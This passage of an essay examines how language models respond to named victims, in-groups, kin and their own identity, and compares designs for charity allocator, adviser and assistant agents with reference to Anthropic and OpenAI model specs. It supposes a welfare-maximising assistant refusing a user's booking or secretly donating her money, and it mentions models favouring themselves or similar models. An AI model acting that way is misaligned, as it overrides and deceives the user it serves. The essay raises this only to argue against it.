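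Raiyan also taught models about the identifiable victim effect before they gave. The gap between the appeals grew from 36 cents to 54 cents, because gifts to the statistical victims fell while gifts to the identified child stayed the same. Raiyan calls this a close replication of the human result, but in the 2007 experiment the gifts to Rokia fell instead. A summary table also lists teaching as reducing *d* from 0.35 to 0.19. Both numbers resemble figures for other measures in the experiment, since the gap before teaching was $0.356 and 0.19 was the size of the fall in gifts to statistical victims. The table is probably wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence that teaching helps.

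### Larger numbers and more distant children

The models' average gift fell from $3.29 for one hungry child to $2.38 for three million. This is compassion fade, because the total fell, though Raiyan calls it psychophysical numbing. In the formula used earlier for people, k is about −0.02. The number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, and two models did not respond to it. The prompt about one child also gave her name and age, so leaving out those details may account for some of the fall.

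People who compare one child with a group typically prefer to help the group. When models divided $5 between one child, Rokia, and a fund for millions of people, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28 on average, and kept the rest. In this respect, they favoured the single victim more than people usually do.

To test the effect of cultural distance, Raiyan described a sick girl in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali. The American girl received an average of $4.08 and the Malian girl $3.80, while donations for the corresponding statistical appeals differed by only eight cents. Raiyan attributes the 28-cent gap between the girls largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American girl and $2.76 to the Malian. But if all sixteen models count equally, GPT-OSS-20B accounts for only about 11 cents of the gap.

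Identification had a much larger effect in this experiment, with a *d* of about 1 or more at every distance. The prompt invited gifts towards "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical appeals described no treatment. A model could have withheld money for that reason alone.

### In-groups and the value of lives

A model has no nationality, so researchers sometimes assign it one. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told four models to take on an identity, such as a white person or a person from Japan. Each model then read about an event in another person's life, such as a string of job rejections, and predicted how strongly that person had felt an emotion. The researchers used 6,050 events that real people had reported, and varied the race, nationality and religion of both the assigned identity and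 the person in the event.

Models usually predicted stronger emotions when both people belonged to the same group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations for race, 2.4 for nationality and 2.0 for religion. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2, and the religion gap clearly reversed with two other wordings of the assigned identity. The standard deviations describe averages over thousands of events, so a large gap need not mean a large difference on the original scale of 0 to 100. A model told to play a member of a group may also be portraying that group's prejudices, and predicting somebody's sadness is different from deciding whether to help.

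Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assigned no identity. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve to the choices:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

U is the value of N lives in a given country, and a and b are estimated for that country. Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Pakistan, and b is 0.7 higher for Pakistan. Since ln(2) is about 0.7, two American lives then have the same value as one Pakistani life. (Each extra life adds less value as N grows, as in psychophysical numbing, but the logarithm builds this in.)

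GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. We would not expect this ranking if the model had absorbed an American in-group bias from its training text. The model might have assumed that people in poorer countries need help more, and its choices did not rule this out.

Critics doubt that such rankings belong to the model at all. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries changed with its deployment context. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They were criticising earlier studies of moral judgement, but any exchange rate between lives that is based on choices between two options also needs to stay the same when the options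 are relabelled.

Rankings can also vary with what researchers ask about. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much compensation people in different countries should receive for waiting. All five more often set amounts lower than national income would predict for people in Asia and South America. Oceania ranked highest. If GPT-4o's ranking of lives reflected a general preference for people in Asia, we might expect higher amounts there.

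### Relatives and strangers

The closest test of whether language models favor kin concerns reporting crimes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described a witness to an assault, burglary or fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

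The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was someone close to them. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people. So the models had evidently learned that people protect their relatives, but mostly did not show the same loyalty in their answers about themselves.

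When asked for its own decision, a model could also answer as an outsider, because the culprit was the witness's brother or parent, not the model's. The relatives were socially closer to the witness than the acquaintances were, so the experiment can't separate kinship from familiarity. Turning in a brother is also a different act from giving his medicine to a stranger. A test of partiality in helping would have a model advise a user who can pay for the same treatment for either a cousin or a stranger.

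Models also tend to endorse impartiality as a principle. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) used statements like those in Kahane and colleagues' questionnaire, including one that people should not favour those who are physically or emotionally close to them. Most models favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. However, agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, and even among effective altruists such agreement did not predict more effective giving.

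Language models can favour themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own names with favourable words when the prompt told them which model they were, and the preference disappeared without that cue. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured the assigned name instead. Human kin recognition can go wrong in a similar way because it also depends on cues, which can be misleading.

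Models may also favour others that resemble them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. One of its measures compares how two models rate 90 moral statements. Random answers score about 0.5 on this measure, so a score of 0.5 is not comparable to the genetic relatedness of 1/2 between full siblings. Similar models could also cooperate without any concern for each other. Two copies of one program facing the same choice will probably choose alike, so a model that calculates only its own payoff could still do better by cooperating.

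## What the mismatch implies for the design of artificial agents

People can now use language models as *agents* that make payments, send messages and fill in forms, so the biases researchers have measured in models' hypothetical gifts could affect real ones. How an agent should treat relatives, strangers and named victims depends a good deal on whom it works for.

### Three jobs after a flood

Suppose a river floods a small town and forty families lose their homes. A relief charity uses an agent, the *allocator*, to divide its fund among them. Helen, who lives abroad, has £500 to give and asks another agent, her *adviser*, where to send it. Her brother Tom, one of the flooded householders, uses an agent, his *assistant*, to fill in his claim and chase the charity for a reply.

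The allocator handles money that donors gave for flood victims in general. It can give a family more if they have a new baby or no insurance. If Tom turns out to be a cousin of the charity's director, the allocator should ignore that, as an honest human official would.

Helen's £500 is hers to use as she decides. Her adviser should tell her what the money would do in the town and what it might do elsewhere, including anywhere it would do more. If she then decides to send it to Tom, the adviser should help her.

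Tom's assistant should argue his case as well as the facts allow, and it doesn't have to point out that the neighbours are worse off. But it must not invent damage or hide an insurance payment, because a false claim takes money from the other families.

These agents can treat Tom differently without being inconsistent. An allocator can divide the fund fairly even if every claimant has an assistant that favours them, much as a judge can reach a fair verdict after hearing a lawyer for each side. This works only if the families' assistants are about equally good. If Tom has an excellent one and his neighbours write their own claims, the charity will have to make sure it rewards need rather than good writing.

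### The argument from having no genes

It is tempting to argue directly from the evolutionary story to impartial machines:

1. Natural selection favoured human partiality because it served the helper's genes.
2. An artificial agent has no genes to serve.
3. So an artificial agent should be impartial.

The first premise is roughly right, though it leaves out reciprocity and upbringing, and the second is true. But the conclusion follows only if partiality is justified solely by the interests of whoever shows it, and that is false. Tom's solicitor would fail him if she gave all forty families' claims the same weight as his, even if she had no relatives in the town and nothing to gain from his new roof. The reasons for favouring Tom belong to Tom and Helen. If philosophers who defend partiality are right about the value of relationships like theirs, an agent can act on Helen's reasons without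 having a family of its own.

The argument also implies that the agent should be indifferent to suffering, because selection favoured compassion as well as partiality. An agent without relatives has no reason of its own to put a brother before a stranger, but it could help neither. If developers want it to give weight to everyone's interests, they have to build that in.

An artificial agent may still show self-serving favouritism even though it has no genes. Companies keep and sell the models that customers like, which is a kind of selection. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success. It also says that Anthropic does not want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help people. Without some such precaution, a model could come to favour whoever is paying,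 for a reason that has as little to do with right and wrong as kin selection does.

A more modest conclusion that still holds is that the agent has no family, so only someone else's relationship or the job it is doing can justify any favour it shows. The allocator has neither justification. Unlike a human official who slips his nephew extra money, it cannot even offer love as an excuse.

### Copying people, maximising welfare, or giving reasons for partiality

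One possible design is an agent that judges as most people would. Its decisions would seldom shock anyone, and people may be responding to something that no moral theory has yet captured. Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral intuitions as data even when nobody can justify them systematically, but this is a much weaker requirement than copying them.

The developer of an agent that copies human judgements would have to choose which ones to copy, since people's answers differ between countries and depend on whether they see appeals side by side or one at a time. A developer who relied on the famous experiments would also train the agent to favour Rokia more than people do. When a photograph sways one donor, one gift is misdirected, but an agent with the same weakness would repeat the mistake for everyone who used it.

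An agent could instead *maximise welfare impartially*, by counting everyone's well-being equally and choosing the option with the highest expected total. This is attractive for an allocator because need is the only claim anyone has on the fund. The main practical worry is that a cheap, well-studied treatment will look better than help for a problem that nobody has measured, and the agent may mistake missing data for a lack of need.

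The design suits an assistant much less well. Suppose Helen asks her assistant to book a £600 flight so that she can help Tom clear the mud out of his kitchen. If spending the £600 on mosquito nets would do more good, a maximiser has a reason to refuse, or to buy a cheaper ticket and quietly donate the difference. Defenders can fairly reply that a far-sighted maximiser would book the flight, because nobody would use an assistant that did otherwise. But Helen's ticket would then depend on the agent's estimate of how much trust it would lose, which she can't check. If the agent could donate £5 of her money without her ever noticing, it might calculate that it should.

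The remaining design starts from equal concern and allows partiality only where a relationship or role justifies it. Helen's love for her brother is a reason for her assistant to book the flight, but not for the charity's allocator to favour Tom.

Somebody then has to decide which relationships justify favouritism. Brothers and close friends are easy cases, but users may also want an agent to favour their compatriots, their church or their race. One possible test is whether everyone could have the same permission. Favouring one's brother passes this test, but so does favouring one's race, since members of every race could favour their own. To exclude race, we need an account of what makes a relationship worth having, such as a shared history or responsibility for each other. Two strangers of the same race have neither, unlike siblings who grew up together. Compatriots are harder to classify,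 because they pay for one another's schools and hospitals but mostly never meet.

This design also does little for distant people in need. If every assistant looks after its own user, rich people will tend to get more of the help. Someone who accepts Singer's argument will say that the design gives machines the same indifference that people ought to overcome. An adviser can't make donors care, but it can reduce the problem by telling them plainly what their money could do.

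Even so, the design based on relationships and roles seems the most defensible, because it is the only one that gives a sensible answer for all the agents in the flooded town. Copying people would build in their inconsistencies, and maximising welfare would make it hard for Helen to have an assistant of her own. The design based on relationships and roles is vague, though, because developers can't list in advance every relationship that justifies a favour.

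### Swapping the descriptions

Helen may have a reason to help Tom before others because she is his sister. Knowing a child's name or having seen her photograph seldom gives anyone a reason to help her first, since the other children have names and faces too. Such details can matter as evidence. A photograph of a missing roof supports a claim for repairs, and a name lets the charity check that nobody has claimed twice, but a plain sentence with the same information ought to have the same effect. If the charity has promised a family the next house, it also has a reason to keep that promise, however little anyone knows about them.

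Developers can test whether an agent responds to presentation by swapping the descriptions and keeping everything else the same. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has £12,000 to allocate. One girl needs an operation that costs £8,000, and forty children with another disease each need a £300 course of drugs. All forty-one will die without treatment, and treatment would give each the same length and quality of life. If the agent pays for the operation, the remaining £4,000 covers drugs for thirteen others, saving fourteen children in total. If it spends everything on drugs, it saves forty.

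In one version, the agent reads about Amina, aged seven, with a photograph and a paragraph about her family, while the others are just "forty children". In the other version, Amina becomes "one child", and the forty get names, photographs and paragraphs. The costs, the illnesses and the number of children stay the same. Suppose that the developers run each version 100 times:

| What the agent reads | Runs in which it pays for the operation | Average spent on the operation | Average number of children saved |
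|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's story, and "forty children" | 70 | £5,600 | 21.8 |
| "One child", and forty stories | 20 | £1,600 | 34.8 |

With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 runs, so a gap of 50 is good evidence that the descriptions changed the agent's decisions. With only ten runs of each version, a gap of four could easily be luck. Telling Amina's story and leaving out the others' leads to an average of thirteen more deaths.

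An agent can be consistent and still choose badly. If it paid for the operation in 70 runs of each version, it would pass the swap test but save only 21.8 children on average instead of 40. So developers should measure the number saved as well as the gap between versions. Some people would defend giving the girl a small chance, because it seems unfair to give her none just because her illness is expensive to treat. That chance should be the same however the agent learns about her.

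A real test would need many names and stories, because 200 runs with Amina show only how the agent responds to her. It should also vary the order and labels of the options, since Oh and Demberg found that relabelling alone can change a model's moral choices.

The same method can test how an agent responds to relationships. A photograph should make no difference to an allocator, an assistant or an adviser, but the right response to a relationship depends on the agent's job. Suppose the testers tell the agent in only one version that the girl is Helen's niece. An allocator spending the charity's money should make the same decision in both versions. An assistant that Helen asks to spend her own £12,000 on her niece's operation can properly do so every time. Her adviser's recommendation may change, but its estimate of how many children each choice would save should stay the same.

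### What people want from impartial machines

The best-known evidence on what people want from such machines is about self-driving cars and predates today's chatbots. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports six surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan conducted in 2015. They asked 1,928 Americans in all about cars that would have to kill either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

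In another study, people imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. A law requiring the sacrifice would not easily solve the problem, because the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. If self-driving cars prevent accidents, a law that discourages people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

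So people seem to want other people's machines to be impartial and their own to be loyal. These wishes are consistent when the machines have different jobs, as when Tom wants a fair allocator and a loyal assistant. They are harder to defend for cars. An owner's wish to live is a good reason for her car to protect her, but it hardly justifies killing ten people on the pavement. The answers also come from people who were only imagining buying a car and having an accident that few drivers will ever face.

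*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People trusted artificial advisers on moral questions less than human ones. They also trusted advisers of either kind less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Even people who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

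This distrust may be prudent, since an adviser who cares only about total welfare might recommend something very bad for the person asking. It doesn't show that utilitarian advice is wrong, but an adviser does no good if donors ignore it. Caviola and Greene's split gifts suggest a way around this problem, because donors can make them without accepting any moral theory.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

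Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2023 version listed principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, Claude uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own replies, so the company can shape how Claude treats strangers more directly than it could through raters' tastes alone.

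Anthropic distinguishes Claude's *principals*, on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should consider without taking instructions from them. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent the other side's interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

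This is close to the design based on relationships and roles, and it fits Tom's assistant well. But in the sentence that compares Claude to a contractor, Anthropic also tells it to do what is "most beneficial" when a client's wishes conflict with other people's well-being. Taken literally, that is the maximiser's rule. Unlike a maximiser, a contractor who obeys every safety code can still build a client's swimming pool while the family next door has no roof. The safety-code reading fits the negotiation example better, because a negotiator who always did what was most beneficial overall would sometimes have to give way to the other side.

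Anthropic's *hard constraints*, a short list of things Claude must never do, also restrict Claude's own actions rather than setting an outcome for it to maximise. They forbid Claude to help with a biological attack, but do not give it the goal of preventing such attacks. Claude should not undermine human oversight even if doing so would stop somebody else's attack. Anthropic admits that this has unattractive implications and accepts them for the sake of predictability.

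OpenAI is more explicit in rejecting the impartial maximiser. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. They should follow a *chain of command*, an order of authority for instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* put rules that nobody can override first, then system instructions, developers, users and default guidelines. An agent following these rules would get Helen her flight, and it should also keep to a scope of work agreed with the user, as a consultant does, limit side effects and disclose any it cannot reverse.

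The interests of outsiders serve mainly as a limit on what an agent may do. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that one of the company's aims is to prevent its models from seriously harming "users or others". OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, but the changes it announced were mostly about teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do.

These rules give the charity's allocator less guidance. It acts for the charity, so how fairly it treats the forty families will depend largely on what the charity asks for. Anthropic does include the equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values Claude should weigh, in no particular order. If the charity says only "help those most in need", any habit the agent has of responding to names and stories could influence how it decides what the charity left unspecified. Both companies also warn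 that their models may not behave as the documents describe, so there is good reason to run swap tests.

### Appeals that a model writes

Agents may also affect giving by writing the appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short social-media posts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, with posts by people, all asking for donations to real American cancer research charities. In the first experiment, 658 Americans each saw three posts of each kind, without knowing who had written them, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities. On average, a model-written post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for a post written by students with training in behavioural science.

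To give human writers a better chance, the researchers then recruited 164 members of the public, asked them to write some of their posts for people like themselves, and promised $10 to each of the ten people whose posts were most successful. The model's posts again did better, by 13.3% to 10.5%, among 642 new participants. Tailoring a post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised donations in this experiment (13.7%, against 11.1% for a general post), but not in the first.

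These gaps are worth less than a third of a cent each. Because the posts competed for the same ten cents, some of the model's extra money would probably have gone to the human-written appeals, and the experiments can't show whether people would give more in total. The human writers were not professional fundraisers. OpenAI retired the model, GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT in June 2026, and its successors may write better appeals. Caffier and colleagues did not vary whether a post described a particular patient, so the results don't show whether a model raises more money by describing one.

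A charity may still ask an agent to write about a named child. A language model can easily invent a convincing one, but presenting her as real would be a lie. If she is real, her family should have agreed to the use of her story. Many people who read about a child who needs an operation will assume that their gift pays for it, so the appeal should say if gifts go into a general fund. If these conditions are met, her story can help readers understand what an illness does to a child in a way that a number such as "forty children" does not.

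An adviser should be more careful than a copywriter, because everyone knows that a fundraising letter is meant to raise money, but Helen asked her adviser for help in choosing. Anthropic permits Claude to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it counts selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression. Those rules cover what Claude asserts, while its rules about avoiding harm govern persuasive text users ask it to write. So an adviser may tell Helen about Amina, but it must also give her the figures for the other children, even if the story alone would move her more. Anthropic suggests checking whether the person would be upset to learn how Claude was trying to influence them.

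The case for not manipulating donors has to rest on Helen's right to make up her own mind about her own money. An impartial maximiser might object that saving a child's life justifies a little manipulation. At present, manipulation would probably achieve very little, because showing donors an identified victim hardly increases giving in the large replications, and donors who found out might stop listening. But future models may learn to tell stories that work much better, so the case can't depend on the stories failing.

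Even a true story can mislead when an agent tells it to everyone. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending it the same message, because how it answers is more like a policy than a single choice. Suppose 1,000 donors with £20 each ask where to give, and the agent tells them all about Amina. Together they send £20,000 for an operation that costs £8,000. The £12,000 left over would have paid for drugs for all forty other children.
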